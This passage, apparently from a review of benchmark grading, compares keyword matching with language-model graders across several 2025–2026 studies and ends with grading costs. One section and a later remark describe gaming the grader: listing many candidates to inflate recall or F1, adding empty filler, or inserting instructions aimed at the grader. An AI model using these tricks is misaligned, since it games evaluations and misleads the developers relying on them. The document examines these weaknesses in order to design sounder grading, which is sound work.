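| Causal reasoning | 4.92 | 3.17 | 35.6% |
| Factuality | 5.00 | 2.21 | 55.8% |
| Hallucination | 5.00 | 2.48 | 50.4% |
| Average | 4.89 | 2.82 | 42.3% |

The grader was a language model, Qwen3-32B. The figures show that this model can detect these errors, but they don't show how a keyword scorer would perform, because the paper didn't test one. A keyword scorer would probably catch many of the swapped entities, because the expected names would be missing. It would miss errors where only the relation had changed, unless the keywords included the relation.

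The result supports the model grader, but less strongly than the falls in score suggest. The corrupted answers averaged 2.82 on a scale that starts at 1, so they still earned about 46% of the available points, and some of them could have scored high. Both kinds of answer were also edited copies of the reference, which are probably easier to grade than answers another model wrote from scratch.

### Token overlap in a clinical-records study

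*Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (Basu, 2026) directly compares the two kinds of grader. Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, answered 83 questions about the hospital records of 74 patients. The records were too long for Qwen to read in full, so Basu tried several ways of choosing which parts to show it, including a cross-encoder (a neural network that re-ranks search results) and Basu's own selector, QCCS. The token-overlap grader accepted an answer if it contained at least half of the expected answer's tokens. The model grader, Claude Haiku, received the question and the evidence from the record, and replied yes or no.

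| What the model read | Accepted by token overlap | Accepted by Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Record cut to a fixed length | 3 (3.6%) | 3 (3.6%) |
| Keyword search results | 1 (1.2%) | 2 (2.4%) |
| Keyword search, headings removed | 3 (3.6%) | 1 (1.2%) |
| Embedding search results | 4 (4.8%) | 2 (2.4%) |
| Cross-encoder results | 8 (9.6%) | 1 (1.2%) |
| QCCS selection | 7 (8.4%) | 21 (25.3%) |

Basu emphasises the cross-encoder, which scored 9.6% by token overlap (eight answers) and 1.2% by model grader (one answer). The paper's most extreme contrast, 44.4% against 0% for answers found in one part of the timeline, is a difference of four answers out of nine. Both graders marked the same answers, so the gap between eight and one is unlikely to be due to chance alone (a sign test gives *p* between 0.02 and 0.04, depending on whether token overlap also accepted the one answer that the model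 grader accepted). But it is the largest gap in that direction among six systems, so it probably overstates the usual difference.

When asked whether a patient takes lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, the model replied that the medication section mentions lisinopril. This reply was accepted, with a token overlap of 100%, although it did not answer the question.

For QCCS, by contrast, Haiku accepted three times as many answers as token overlap did. Across all six systems, token overlap accepted 26 answers and Haiku accepted 30, so token overlap was not the more lenient grader. The two graders accepted different answers, so they ranked the systems differently. The cross-encoder came first under token overlap and tied for last under Haiku.

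No clinician checked the answers, so Haiku's verdicts can't be treated as ground truth. Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a second model from the same developer, each accepted one of the cross-encoder's answers, but not the same one, and their kappa was slightly negative. Haiku also accepted only 10.8% of answers when Qwen received the sentence that Basu had identified as the evidence, but 25.3% with QCCS, which usually left that sentence out. Basu attributes this to many questions needing several parts of the record. Haiku may also have accepted plausible answers that the record did not support, and only an expert reading could settle this.

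### Keyword, model and human scores in ARCagent

*ARCagent* (Chen, 2026) compares keyword, model-grader and human scores on questions about ME/CFS, or chronic fatigue syndrome, a disease on which medical guidelines contradict one another. The benchmark has 1,200 questions, each with a list of key points that a good answer should cover. The model grader, Llama 3.1 8B, judged each key point three times and took the majority verdict. Averaged over eleven systems, the keyword score was 73.2, the model grader's score 83.1 and the human score 83.3.

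Keyword matching scored every system 5.7 to 16.2 points below its human rating. GPT-5.5 lost the most and fell from third place to sixth. This is mainly evidence that keyword matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently. It may also have given credit to some false answers, but these can't be identified from a net score because the two kinds of error offset each other.

The model grader's average is near-perfect partly by luck, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. It scored BioMedLM 3.4 points above the human rating and GPT-5.5 3.3 points below. It also put Chen's own system, ARCagent, 4.2 points ahead of Grok-4.20, while Grok was half a point ahead in the human scores.

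The human scores are a weak standard. Three medical graduate students rated only 50 question-answer pairs, on scales for accuracy, caution, citations, usefulness and scope. If the pairs were spread evenly over the eleven systems, each system had four or five. The students' ratings also measure something different from the share of key points covered, so a match to within 0.2 points is weak evidence that the model grader judged individual answers correctly.

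### Gaining score by listing candidates

Keyword recall never falls when an answer gets longer, so a model can raise its score by naming more candidates. Suppose a question asks for the three genes responsible for an effect, and the pathway contains 30 plausible genes. An answer that names two of the three and no others has a recall of 0.67, while an answer that lists all 30 has a recall of 1.00 without identifying which three are responsible.

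Scoring by F1, which also counts the wrong names, puts these two in the right order, with 0.80 for the first and 0.18 for the second. It still rewards listing over guessing. If *k* of *N* candidates are correct and a model names *m* at random, it gets *mk*/*N* right on average, so its expected F1 is

2*mk* / (*N*(*m* + *k*))

which rises with *m*. Three random guesses score 0.10 on average, compared with 0.18 for the full list. A model with no idea should therefore name everything.

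This can happen without any intention to cheat. A model that hedges by mentioning several possibilities will match more keywords than one that gives a single answer, and developers who train a model to raise a keyword score will tend to encourage such lists. Model graders have similar weaknesses. Gharsallah and colleagues cite evidence that empty sentences such as "the document discusses" can raise the scores that some small trained checkers give.

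### Partial defences

Benchmark authors can list forbidden terms that make an answer fail. Forbidding "increases" would reject the aspirin claim with the wrong direction, but it would also reject the true statement "Aspirin inhibits COX-1, which reduces clotting and increases the risk of bleeding". The versions with swapped roles and reversed cause contain only words from the reference, so forbidding any word in them would reject the reference too.

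Length limits make it harder to match a keyword by listing many candidate answers. *H2HMem* (2026), a benchmark of chatbot memory, includes a token precision score, which has a similar effect because irrelevant words lower it. A short false sentence that contains the right words still passes both tests, and a correct answer can fail because it is long.

Penalising length can even make a score agree less with expert ratings. *Comparison of Unsupervised Metrics for Evaluating Judicial Decision Extraction* (Litvak, Kostin and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scores with 7,168 expert ratings of passages extracted from 1,000 Russian court decisions. One score, the share of a decision's 50 most distinctive terms that appeared in the extract, had a correlation of 0.51 with the ratings. Combining it with precision, which penalises extra words, reduced the correlation to 0.31 because the experts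 tended to prefer longer extracts.

A relation triple preserves more of the claim than keywords do. The question writer records the key as (aspirin, inhibits, COX-1), and a program extracts triples from the answer and compares them with the key. An answer that swaps the roles produces (COX-1, inhibits, aspirin), which does not match. But a triple has no field for a quantity or condition, and adding fields creates more chances for extraction errors. The extractor is usually a language model, so the method also loses most of its cost advantage.

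Scoring with triples can also have the same weakness as keyword recall. In BIOME-Bench, a model picks the reference tuples that an answer supports, and the score is the share picked, so a false addition cannot lower it. Of ten systems, Qwen3-32B had the highest coverage at 45.4%, but the lowest model-graded scores for causal reasoning and factuality. Qwen3-32B was also both the extractor and the grader, which makes the comparison less reliable, but Wei and colleagues also conclude that coverage mainly measures breadth, not the correctness of a causal explanation.

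A program can instead break the answer and the reference into short claims and have a model compare them. Gharsallah and colleagues tested this on 500 answers, made from 100 references at five levels of corruption. The scores followed the level of corruption more closely than those of six models that graded each answer as a whole. Because a model makes the comparison, this method is model grading rather than an improved keyword matcher.

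A grader can give partial credit for a near miss by measuring its distance from the correct answer in an ontology, a hierarchy of related concepts. This makes sense when an answer is too general, such as "cyclooxygenase" for "COX-1". But neighbouring concepts can be medical opposites. Hypokalaemia is too little potassium in the blood and hyperkalaemia too much, and the US National Library of Medicine's subject headings list both directly under water-electrolyte imbalance. A grader that gave credit for closeness would give partial credit to an answer that named the opposite condition. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes a program that makes negated versions of scientific claims by replacing a concept with another from UMLS, a large medical vocabulary. If the two concepts were close, the false claim would earn partial credit. Measuring the distance between concepts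 also doesn't detect swapped roles or reversed cause and effect.

### When a match is close to a correctness check

Keyword matching works much better when the question states the whole claim except for one missing term, as in "Which enzyme does aspirin inhibit in platelets to reduce clotting? Reply with one gene symbol." The question already gives the relation, direction and condition, so only "PTGS1", the gene symbol for COX-1, makes the claim true. If the program accepts only one symbol, the model can't answer with a negation or a list. The remaining problem is mostly synonyms, which database identifiers can largely solve for genes and drugs.

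ReFACT uses exact match to grade one of its tasks because BERTScore had failed to penalise subtle scientific errors. In this task, a model sees a false answer with the wrong entity marked and has to supply the original entity. GPT-4o scored 28%. The matching rule ignores only differences in spacing, so it may have rejected some correct synonyms, but a false entity could not pass by resembling the right one.

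In another BIOME-Bench task, the missing item is the relation between two molecules. A model is given the molecules, their states and the biological condition, and picks the relation from a fixed list. The ten systems chose the reference relation between 42% and 55% of the time, and scoring them required no model grader. Matching the relation tests direction, which keyword recall ignores in a free explanation. But some labels overlap. Models often chose "activates" where the reference had "regulates", and an exact match cannot show whether the more specific label was true.

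Matching also has some support in extraction, where a good answer reuses the source's words. In the court-decision study, term coverage correlated more strongly with expert ratings (0.51) than GPT-4.1 mini's scores did (0.38). The comparison is uneven because Litvak and colleagues measured coverage on whole decisions and the model's scores on single passages. Averaging ratings over a decision removes some of their noise, which can raise a correlation.

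Free explanations are harder to grade by word overlap. In *Reading Between the Chapters*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had a language model write questions that connect distant chapters of a novel, and obtained two reference answers to each question from different models. Both references usually received good grades, but their average ROUGE-L overlap with each other was only 0.20. A system's answers averaged 0.16 against the references. Sumit and colleagues conclude that overlap cannot separate right answers from wrong ones on this task. The averages do not quite prove that, because a model grader found 83% of the system's answers consistent with the references, so the 0.16 mostly reflects answers judged right. However, a threshold high enough to require close agreement would reject many of the references.

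## How a model grades an answer, and how well it agrees with experts

A model grader can detect when two differently worded explanations make the same claim, which word overlap cannot do. Its accuracy depends heavily on what the prompt contains besides the answer being graded. With a short reference answer, recent graders agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. With only a rubric, agreement ranges from near-human to poor. Graders judging correctness unaided tend to mark wrong answers as correct.

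### One grading call

A grading program fills a template with the question, the response and any reference or rubric, sends the text to a model, and extracts a score from the reply. A template for the insulin question might look like this.

| Part of the prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| Task | Decide whether the response makes the same claim as the reference answer. |
| Rules | Accept other wording and standard synonyms. Reject a response that reverses a direction or adds a false statement. |
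| Question | How does insulin increase the uptake of glucose by muscle cells? |
| Reference answer | Insulin causes the cell to move the glucose transporter GLUT4 from internal vesicles to the cell membrane. |
| Response | SLC2A4 reaches the cell surface. |
| Output format | Give your reason in one sentence, then finish with "Verdict: correct" or "Verdict: incorrect". |

The model might write that SLC2A4 is another name for GLUT4 and that the cell surface is the membrane, followed by "Verdict: correct". The program reads the word after "Verdict:" and records a 1 or a 0. But the answer being graded leaves out the vesicles, and these rules don't specify whether that matters, so two good graders could disagree, just as human annotators would disagree about "December" without a rule for incomplete dates.

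Published prompts are similar but longer. The *YESciEval* prompt for grading summaries of research papers (D'Souza, Babaei Giglou and Münch, 2025) has seven parts, which cover the context, the grader's role, the task, the criterion, the rating scale, the output format and notes on objectivity. The model returns a score from 1 to 5 and a reason in JSON, a format that programs can read directly. *SC-Arena*, a benchmark of single-cell biology (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), requires a score in the form "[Score: X]", where X is a whole number from 0 to 5. For descriptions of cells, it also requires a short justification after the score. Because a model writes its reply in order, a reason that follows the score can help a reader check the score but can't improve it.

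A prompt's layout can matter as much as its wording. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* (Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues, 2026), models graded medical students' summaries of patient cases, with the case included in the prompt. Mistral 7B and Claude Sonnet 4 systematically confused the case with the student's summary until the researchers separated the two with brackets and other delimiters.

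A benchmark program has to extract the score from the grader's reply, just as a matching program has to extract the answer, but this is easier because the benchmark author chooses the grader. Stadler and colleagues passed every reply through a function that enforces a fixed format. Invalid outputs were rare, though more common with the small Mistral 7B. *Calibration of AI large language models with human subject matter experts* (Hassanein, Hussein and colleagues, 2026), a study of dental examinations, used a parser and had two experts assign a score whenever the model's number was unclear. This recovers more scores, but it also adds human judgment to figures that are meant to measure the model.

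Most of these studies set the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. This makes scores more repeatable, although Stadler and colleagues warn that a commercial service can still return different replies to the same prompt.

### With a reference, without one, or with a rubric

The same model can grade in three ways, which differ in what it receives and what it has to decide.

| Mode | What the grader receives | What it decides |
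|---|---|---|
| No reference | Question and response | Whether the response is correct |
| Reference-based | Question, response and reference answer | Whether the response agrees with the reference |
| Rubric or checklist | Question, response and criteria | Which criteria the response meets, or how many points it earns |

Rubric grading is harder when the criteria don't state the correct answer. A grader can check the criterion "says that GLUT4 moves to the cell membrane" by comparing it with the response, but has to know the science to check "is scientifically accurate." Many prompts supply both a reference answer and a rubric.

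Comparing an answer with a reference is usually easier than checking it without one, because the grader doesn't have to solve the problem. If a physics question has the reference answer "32 kJ" and a model writes "3.2 × 10⁴ J", the grader only has to convert units. Without the reference, it would have to work out the energy itself, and if the question is as hard for the grader as for the tested model, the grader is likely to make some of the same mistakes.

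The exceptions are questions with many right answers that are easy to check. If a test asks for a prime factor of 8,051 and the reference is 83, a response of 97 is also right, since 83 × 97 = 8,051. A grader that compares the response with the reference would reject it, while one that checks by division would accept it. Chandak and colleagues use the example of a question that asks for a graph (a network of points and lines) containing a cycle. A program can find a cycle quickly, but deciding whether two large graphs have the same structure can be much harder. (They call this problem NP-hard, but that has been proven for finding one graph inside another, not for comparing two whole graphs.) Comparison would also reject some right answers, because a triangle and a square both contain a cycle but don't match. For computer code and formal proofs, running the code or using a proof checker is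 better than comparing with a reference.

### How much the reference helps

Chandak and colleagues tested how much a reference answer helps with grading, using Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the hardest problems in MATH. They treated the verdicts of Math-Verify, the symbolic checker, as correct and measured each method's agreement with those verdicts using Scott's pi.

| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters), with the reference | 0.98 |
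| Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters), with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3, without the reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, each option judged true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Multiple choice by the probability of each option | 0.07 |

A small model given the reference answer graded much better than a model almost 400 times its size without it. The multiple-choice rows use the same problems with answer options added, so they measure whether choosing the right option predicts writing the right answer. It was a poor predictor. In 85% of the errors in ordinary multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B got the problem right only when it could see the options. Judging the options separately gave an estimated accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from reference-based grading, but pi was low because it often marked different problems as correct.

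For questions answered in words, the researchers graded 800 responses from four leading models on each of two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They removed the answer options and used the correct option as the reference. The human graders could use web search and calculators, and spent more than a minute on each response. Many of the questions made little sense without their options or had several right answers, so the analysis kept only those that both graders considered specific and thought had only one right answer. This left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond.

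On these questions, Qwen3-4B came close to the level of agreement between two people, and larger DeepSeek and Llama models reached it. Graders without the reference answer did worse on both benchmarks. When frontier models graded without it, more than 80% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers. Replacing one reference-based grader with another hardly changed the ranking of the tested models.

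These results strongly support reference-based grading, but the test favours it in one respect. The human annotators compared each answer with the reference, as Math-Verify does, because the questions were too specialised for them to judge any other way. The study therefore measures how well a grader applies a reference, not how often its verdict is true. If a reference is wrong, a grader that follows it counts as right, and an independent grader that spots the error counts as wrong. This probably explains little of the gap between 0.97 and 0.72 on MATH, where few references are wrong, but it could matter more on difficult science questions.

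The results also apply only to questions with one right answer, though it may be worded in different ways. Filtering removed more than half of the questions and raised the share from science and mathematics. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the grader by giving vague answers, listing several candidates or inserting instructions for it. They suggest also reporting a multiple-choice score, so that people can be suspicious of a model that does well only under the model grader.

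Models have also only recently become good at grading answers against a reference. Llama 2 7B Chat, released in July 2023, graded poorly even with the reference, so older findings about model graders may no longer apply to this task.

### Five ways to apply a rubric

Longer answers often need a score rather than a yes or no. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways to get such a score from a model:

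- Single rubric: one call contains the whole rubric, the question and the response.
- Metaprompting: a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail, and the grader uses the new version.
- List of items: the grader checks each required item in a separate call, and a program adds up the results.
- Criteria decomposition: a model splits the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and a program chooses their weights using artificial examples.
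- Prompt optimisation: a software package called DSPy tries many versions of the prompt and keeps the one with the lowest error on artificial examples.

The researchers used four sets of expert-graded work. PERSUADE contains 235 school essays, and HarmBench has 596 responses to harmful requests. BioTAQ has 48 long answers about laboratory biology, each with a list of 1 to 22 required points. TwistDNA has 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software. The table gives GPT-4.1's average error, which is the difference between its score and the experts' as a fraction of the scale's range. TwistDNA is scored from 0 to 6, so an error of 0.038 is about a quarter of a point.

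| Test set | Single rubric | Metaprompting | List or decomposition | Prompt optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 0.134 | 0.131 | 0.136 | 0.202 |
| HarmBench | 0.098 | 0.436 | 0.235 | 0.469 |
| BioTAQ | 0.120 | 0.129 | 0.144 | 0.122 |
| TwistDNA | 0.038 | 0.133 | 0.086 | 0.188 |

The single rubric was best or nearly best on every set. Dev and colleagues recommend it as the default, and it is also the cheapest to build. Their headline result, a fall in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, compares good models with weaker ones using the same single rubric. The weaker models were GPT-4.1 nano on TwistDNA and Prometheus, an older open model trained for grading, on HarmBench. The result doesn't measure the single rubric's advantage over the more complicated methods, which was often close to zero on PERSUADE and BioTAQ.

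Some of the worst results seem to come from broken prompts. On TwistDNA, four of the five models had the same error with prompt optimisation, 0.188, and the same standard error. Four different models would be very unlikely to match this closely unless the prompt made them give the same scores regardless of the work, or the program failed to read their replies. Metaprompting on HarmBench was similar, with four models at 0.436 or 0.437. These results show that automatic prompt-writing can fail badly if nobody checks the output, but they are weak evidence that a detailed rubric is worse than a short one.

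Checking items one at a time reduced the smaller models' error on BioTAQ, from 0.175 to 0.148 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.263 to 0.155 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Dev and colleagues say these differences may be due to chance. That is plausible for GPT-4o mini, but Haiku's two confidence intervals barely touch, so its improvement is probably real. Small models may have trouble applying 22 criteria in one prompt, which larger models seem able to do.

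The study also compared GPT-4.1 with people without special training. Three administrative assistants graded essays and three research assistants graded BioTAQ. GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than theirs on the essays and 1.5 points lower on BioTAQ, where the difference was not statistically significant. This comparison is only a pilot because each group had just three people. The study didn't test reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and all five models it tested are now well behind the best available.

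### Fixed checklists

A general instruction such as "rate the quality of the evidence from 1 to 5" leaves each grader to decide what a 3 means. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, a benchmark of 12,553 unsolved biomedical questions, replaced such ratings with a checklist for each question. A strong model writes five to eight criteria and gives each a weight *w* of 1, 2 or 3. The checklist then stays the same for every response and every grader. For each criterion, the grader gives a value *v* of 1 if the response meets it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

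score = Σ*wv* / Σ*w*

and a score of at least 0.5 counts as solving the question. The rubric suggested earlier for the insulin question gave one point for naming GLUT4, two for its movement to the cell surface and one for its origin. "GLUT4 moves to the cell surface" would score (1 + 2 + 0)/4 = 0.75, while "GLUT4 moves from the cell membrane to internal vesicles" would score 0.25.

Since OpenBioRQ's questions have no known answers, its checklists also give credit for caution. One question is whether therapies aimed at the brain's waste-clearance system could slow Alzheimer's disease. A good response has to mention a particular protein mechanism, acknowledge that no such therapy has entered a trial for the disease, and avoid claiming that one works. A response that says nothing useful still earns credit for avoiding prohibited claims, but it fails the criteria that require facts and evidence.

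The rank correlation between different model graders rose from 0.35 to 0.82 with the checklists, but Jeong has not yet measured the graders' agreement with experts. Graders that share a checklist will also share its mistakes, so they could agree closely on wrong grades.

In another part of the same study, two models from different developers judged whether cited papers supported the claims attached to them. The models agreed with each other (kappa 0.755) more than they agreed with people in a preliminary check by non-experts (kappa 0.29 or 0.51, depending on the comparison). The two models also gave different overall rates of unsupported citations, 15.9% and 10.6%. These results show why agreement between models can't replace a human check, although this human check was too small and too inexpert to show that the models were wrong.

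### Giving the grader a database

Zhao and colleagues' five tasks ask a model to name a cell type from its active genes, describe the cell, predict which genes a given cell type uses, predict the effects of altering a gene, and answer questions from research papers. GPT-4o-mini grades the answers. The researchers give it the correct answer and relevant material so that it does not have to rely on its own knowledge of biology. This material comes from sources such as the Cell Ontology (a hierarchy of cell types), databases of genes and proteins, or the paper behind the question.

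In one example, the correct answer is a particular subtype of natural killer cell, "CD16-positive, CD56-dim", and the model answers "natural killer cell", which is two levels too general in the hierarchy. This response would typically earn 3 out of 5, whereas exact match would give it nothing. However, the rubric can give too much credit for naming a closely related subtype, such as a CD4+ T cell instead of a CD8+ one, although the two have different roles in the immune system. Giving credit for closeness in an ontology has the same weakness.

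Zhao and colleagues report rank correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 between the grader's scores and database measures for three tasks. For cell types, the measure is distance in the Cell Ontology. The grader had access to the relevant part of that hierarchy, so the correlation mainly shows that it used the material. The evidence from experts is more independent, but it covers only 30 pairs of responses for each task. Two experts compared the responses in each pair, and the grader's rankings correlated with their preferences at 0.84 for cell descriptions and 0.82 for questions from papers.

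The study didn't test the same grader without the databases, so it can't show how much they helped. They probably help most when the reference is a rare name the grader might not recognise, and least when the reference already explains the answer.

### Medical short answers

Examinations are some of the best tests of rubric grading, because medical schools already have real answers and experienced markers. In *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading*, Sidali, Soret and colleagues (2026) tested models on 902 students' answers to 12 questions on liver and digestive diseases. Three doctors scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, and the majority score was the standard. The models received the question, examples of correct answers, any marking guidelines and the scoring scale. The table uses weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Most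 models graded every answer twice.

| Grader | Agreement with the doctors' majority | Agreement between its two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 and 0.90 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o3 (probably OpenAI's o3) | 0.82 and 0.89 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 0.77 and 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Mistral Pro | 0.63 and 0.56 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.54 | not reported |
| GPT-4o | 0.29 and 0.31 | not reported |

Pairs of doctors agreed at 0.90 to 0.92, so Claude Sonnet 4 looks almost as good as a doctor. This comparison slightly favors the model, because it was measured against the majority of three doctors, which is a more consistent standard than a single doctor. Each doctor agreed with the majority at 0.95 to 0.97, but that figure is inflated because each doctor helped form the majority. A fair comparison would fall between these two ranges.

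GPT-4o's result is surprisingly bad. Sidali and colleagues put many students' answers into one prompt, and some questions had more than a hundred answers. A weaker model might have assigned scores to the wrong students in a long list, which would make its scores look almost random. If so, the result reflects batch grading more than GPT-4o's medical knowledge. Grading one answer per call would be an easy way to test this.

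The last column helps show whether a model's errors are random or repeated. If the errors in two runs were independent, the agreement between the runs would be roughly the product of each run's agreement with the correct scores. For Mistral Pro, that product is 0.63 × 0.56 = 0.35, close to the observed 0.36. Its errors look mostly random, so averaging several runs should help. For Claude Sonnet 4, the product is 0.79 but the observed agreement is 0.93, so it repeats many of its errors, and averaging more runs would do little to correct those.

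Four of the five questions on which the doctors agreed least were also among the worst for the two best models. Unclear marking guidelines would explain this better than a lack of medical knowledge, since the doctors also disagreed on these questions.

Stadler and colleagues show even more clearly that a repeatable grader can be inaccurate. They had four models grade 122 summaries five times, using a six-part rubric and four prompt styles. Claude Sonnet 4 gave almost identical scores every time, but with the best prompt, which included three graded examples and the experts' reasons, it matched only 71% of the experts' scores. Mistral Large matched 77%, GPT-4o 67% and Mistral 7B 60%. Agreement was higher on yes-or-no items, such as factual accuracy, than on items with three levels, such as how well the student had narrowed the possible diagnoses.

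The dental study by Hassanein and colleagues gave its graders no reference answer. ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek-3 received a 12-point rubric and an instruction to act as "an expert dental educator". Their average scores, about 7.0, were close to the experts' 6.8, but on individual answers one model agreed with the experts much more closely than the other. The intraclass correlation, which measures agreement on numerical scores, was 0.87 for DeepSeek-3 and 0.64 for ChatGPT-4. ChatGPT-4's score differed from the experts' by more than three points on 26.9% of answers, compared with 7.5% for DeepSeek-3. Near the pass mark, ChatGPT-4 put 51.5% of answers in a different category from the experts and DeepSeek-3 put 33.3%, so neither should decide alone who passes.

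Both models scored incorrect answers too high. This may be partly due to the rubric, which gives up to three points each for clarity, accuracy, completeness and grammar. An inaccurate answer can earn six points for clarity and grammar alone, which puts it above the study's "incorrect" range of 0 to 5.

The study collected 2,358 answers, but its statistics may come from far fewer. The confidence intervals for the average difference between models and experts are about five times as wide as they would be with 2,358 answers, and are consistent with a sample of about 90. The difference between the two models is still large enough to take seriously, but the rates near the pass mark could depend on a few dozen answers.

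### Leniency

Graders without a reference answer err most consistently by accepting too many wrong answers. This increases *f*, the share of wrong answers accepted, and so raises weak models' scores most. A wrong response can be fluent and relevant, and a grader that can't produce the correct answer itself has little basis for rejecting it.

D'Souza and colleagues tested this by deliberately damaging answers. Their graders could see the abstracts of the source papers but had no reference answer. After the researchers added unrelated sports news to scientific summaries, Llama 3.1 8B still gave them an average of more than 4 out of 5 for correctness. A high score is partly defensible if the science in the rest of the summary is right, but the criterion was whether the answer correctly represented the abstracts, and the added sports news was not in them.

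The researchers then trained the grader to be stricter. Training it only on scores for undamaged answers made it more lenient, and adding training on damaged answers alone made it too harsh. A mixture worked best, producing a grader that gave scores of about 1 to obviously damaged answers, about 3 to subtly damaged ones and fairly high scores to the originals. But the test answers contained the same kinds of damage as the training answers, and no experts checked the scores, so the grader may have learned to spot those edits without getting better at finding ordinary scientific errors.

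When a reliable reference answer exists, giving it to the grader is a simpler remedy. When answers are too long or varied to compare with a reference, specific criteria help because they leave less for the grader to judge. Benchmark authors can also mix some plausible wrong answers into the set being graded and publish how many the grader accepts.

### Preference for a model's own output

A model grader may favour its own text or that of a closely related model. This bias is particularly harmful on a leaderboard because it raises only some models' scores.

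The evidence on whether models favor their own answers when grading is mixed. Chandak and colleagues saw no sign of this bias in three reference-based graders. D'Souza and colleagues had four models grade one another's scientific summaries and also reported no bias, since all four gave Qwen's summaries the highest average scores. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a grader could add half a point to its own summaries and still rank Qwen's first, and without expert scores nobody can tell what score each summary deserved.

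Chandak and colleagues nevertheless call the bias a significant issue in traditional model grading, where the grader has no reference answer. This is compatible with their own result, because a grader has little opportunity for bias when it compares "32 kJ" with a reference, and much more when it judges the quality of a research report.

Using a grader from a developer with no model in the comparison avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. If that isn't possible, a benchmark can use graders from two developers to check whether the ranking changes. When Jeong switched to a grader from another developer, each model's rate of solved questions changed by at most 4.1 points and the ranking stayed the same. This check misses biases that both graders share, such as favoring a style common to all chatbots, but those can be detected by comparing the grader's scores with expert scores separately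 for each tested model.

### Wrong references and missing knowledge

A reference-based grader reproduces the mistakes in its references. If 5% of the references are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 95%, and a weaker model can gain points by repeating a common error. An incomplete reference also makes the grader reject a second right answer, as with the factors of 8,051.

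References written by a model need particular care. Nearly all the papers cited in OpenBioRQ's model-written "gold" answers exist, but when model graders checked about 360 of the citations, they found that roughly 74% did not support the claim attached to them. The benchmark therefore uses these answers only as background when a model drafts the checklists, not as answers to match. This reduces the effect of false claims, but one could still enter a checklist.

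Authors can list several acceptable answers and have experts review them. If time is short, the most useful questions to review are those where several strong models give the same answer and it differs from the reference answer. Sometimes the models share a mistake, but often the reference answer is wrong or the question has two acceptable answers.

Missing domain knowledge affects reference-based graders less, but they still have to recognize that SLC2A4 is GLUT4, or that two drug names refer to the same compound. The prompt can supply those facts from a database, as in SC-Arena, or in a short list of synonyms written by an expert. For long answers, the rubric should state the fact that each criterion requires. Judging whether a proposed mechanism is "plausible" requires knowledge of the field, and the only way to check whether a grader has it is to compare its scores with a specialist's.

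### Changes of grader version

A benchmark's scores can change when its grader does, even if the tested models stay the same. In the study of liver and digestive diseases, agreement between OpenAI's models and the doctors ranged from 0.29 to 0.89. GPT-5 agreed with the doctors less than GPT-4o3 did, so a newer grader is not always better. Zhao and colleagues regraded their whole benchmark with a DeepSeek model, and the rank correlation between the two graders' scores was only 0.67. Repeating one task with the original grader and a new random seed gave a correlation of 0.91, so most of the difference came from the change of model.

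Naming the exact version of a commercial grader, as Stadler and colleagues did by including the release date in the model's name, lets others repeat the work until the company withdraws that version. An open-weight grader is safer because anybody can keep a copy, and Chandak and colleagues show that small open models are already good enough for comparing short answers with a reference. Benchmark authors who have to change graders should regrade the stored responses of all earlier models and compare the old and new graders on the same expert-graded sample.

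## What model grading costs and what makes it cheaper

Using a model to grade short answers against a reference is now so cheap that price is seldom a good reason to use keyword matching instead. A small model can grade 600,000 such answers for about $50. Using a leading model to grade the same number of longer answers against a twelve-item rubric can cost more than $100,000, and paying experts to write the rubrics can cost even more.

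### The cost formula

Providers charge for language models by the token, which is about three quarters of an English word according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. They bill a grader's whole prompt as input and everything it writes, including any reasoning, as output. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic charge five times as much for an output token as for an input token on their main models. The cost of grading a benchmark is

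cost = questions × models × runs × criteria × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

"Runs" is the number of times each model answers each question, and the token counts are for one call to the grader. "Criteria" counts only criteria graded in separate calls, so it is 1 when a single call covers all of them. If several graders grade every answer, the total cost is the sum of their costs.

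### A budget for 600,000 answers

A benchmark that tests 20 models three times each on 10,000 questions produces 600,000 answers. The table below shows the cost of grading them with a small model (GPT-6 Luna) and a leading one (GPT-6.2 Astra). In September 2026, OpenAI charged $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for Luna. In November, Astra cost $8 and $40, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

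The token counts are assumptions. In the first two rows, the prompt contains 250 tokens of instructions, a 150-token question, a 50-token reference answer and a 350-token response. The rubric rows use a longer response, which brings the instructions, question and response to 1,440 tokens in total. Each criterion adds 60 tokens of input and 100 of output.

| Grader and method | Calls | Tokens per call (input + output) | Total cost |
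|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, one verdict | 600,000 | 800 + 10 | $51 |
| Astra, reasoning before the verdict | 600,000 | 800 + 1,000 | $27,840 |
| Luna, 12 criteria in separate calls | 7.2 million | 1,500 + 100 | $1,440 |
| Astra, 12 criteria in separate calls | 7.2 million | 1,500 + 100 | $115,200 |
| Astra, 12 criteria in one call | 600,000 | 2,160 + 1,200 | $39,168 |

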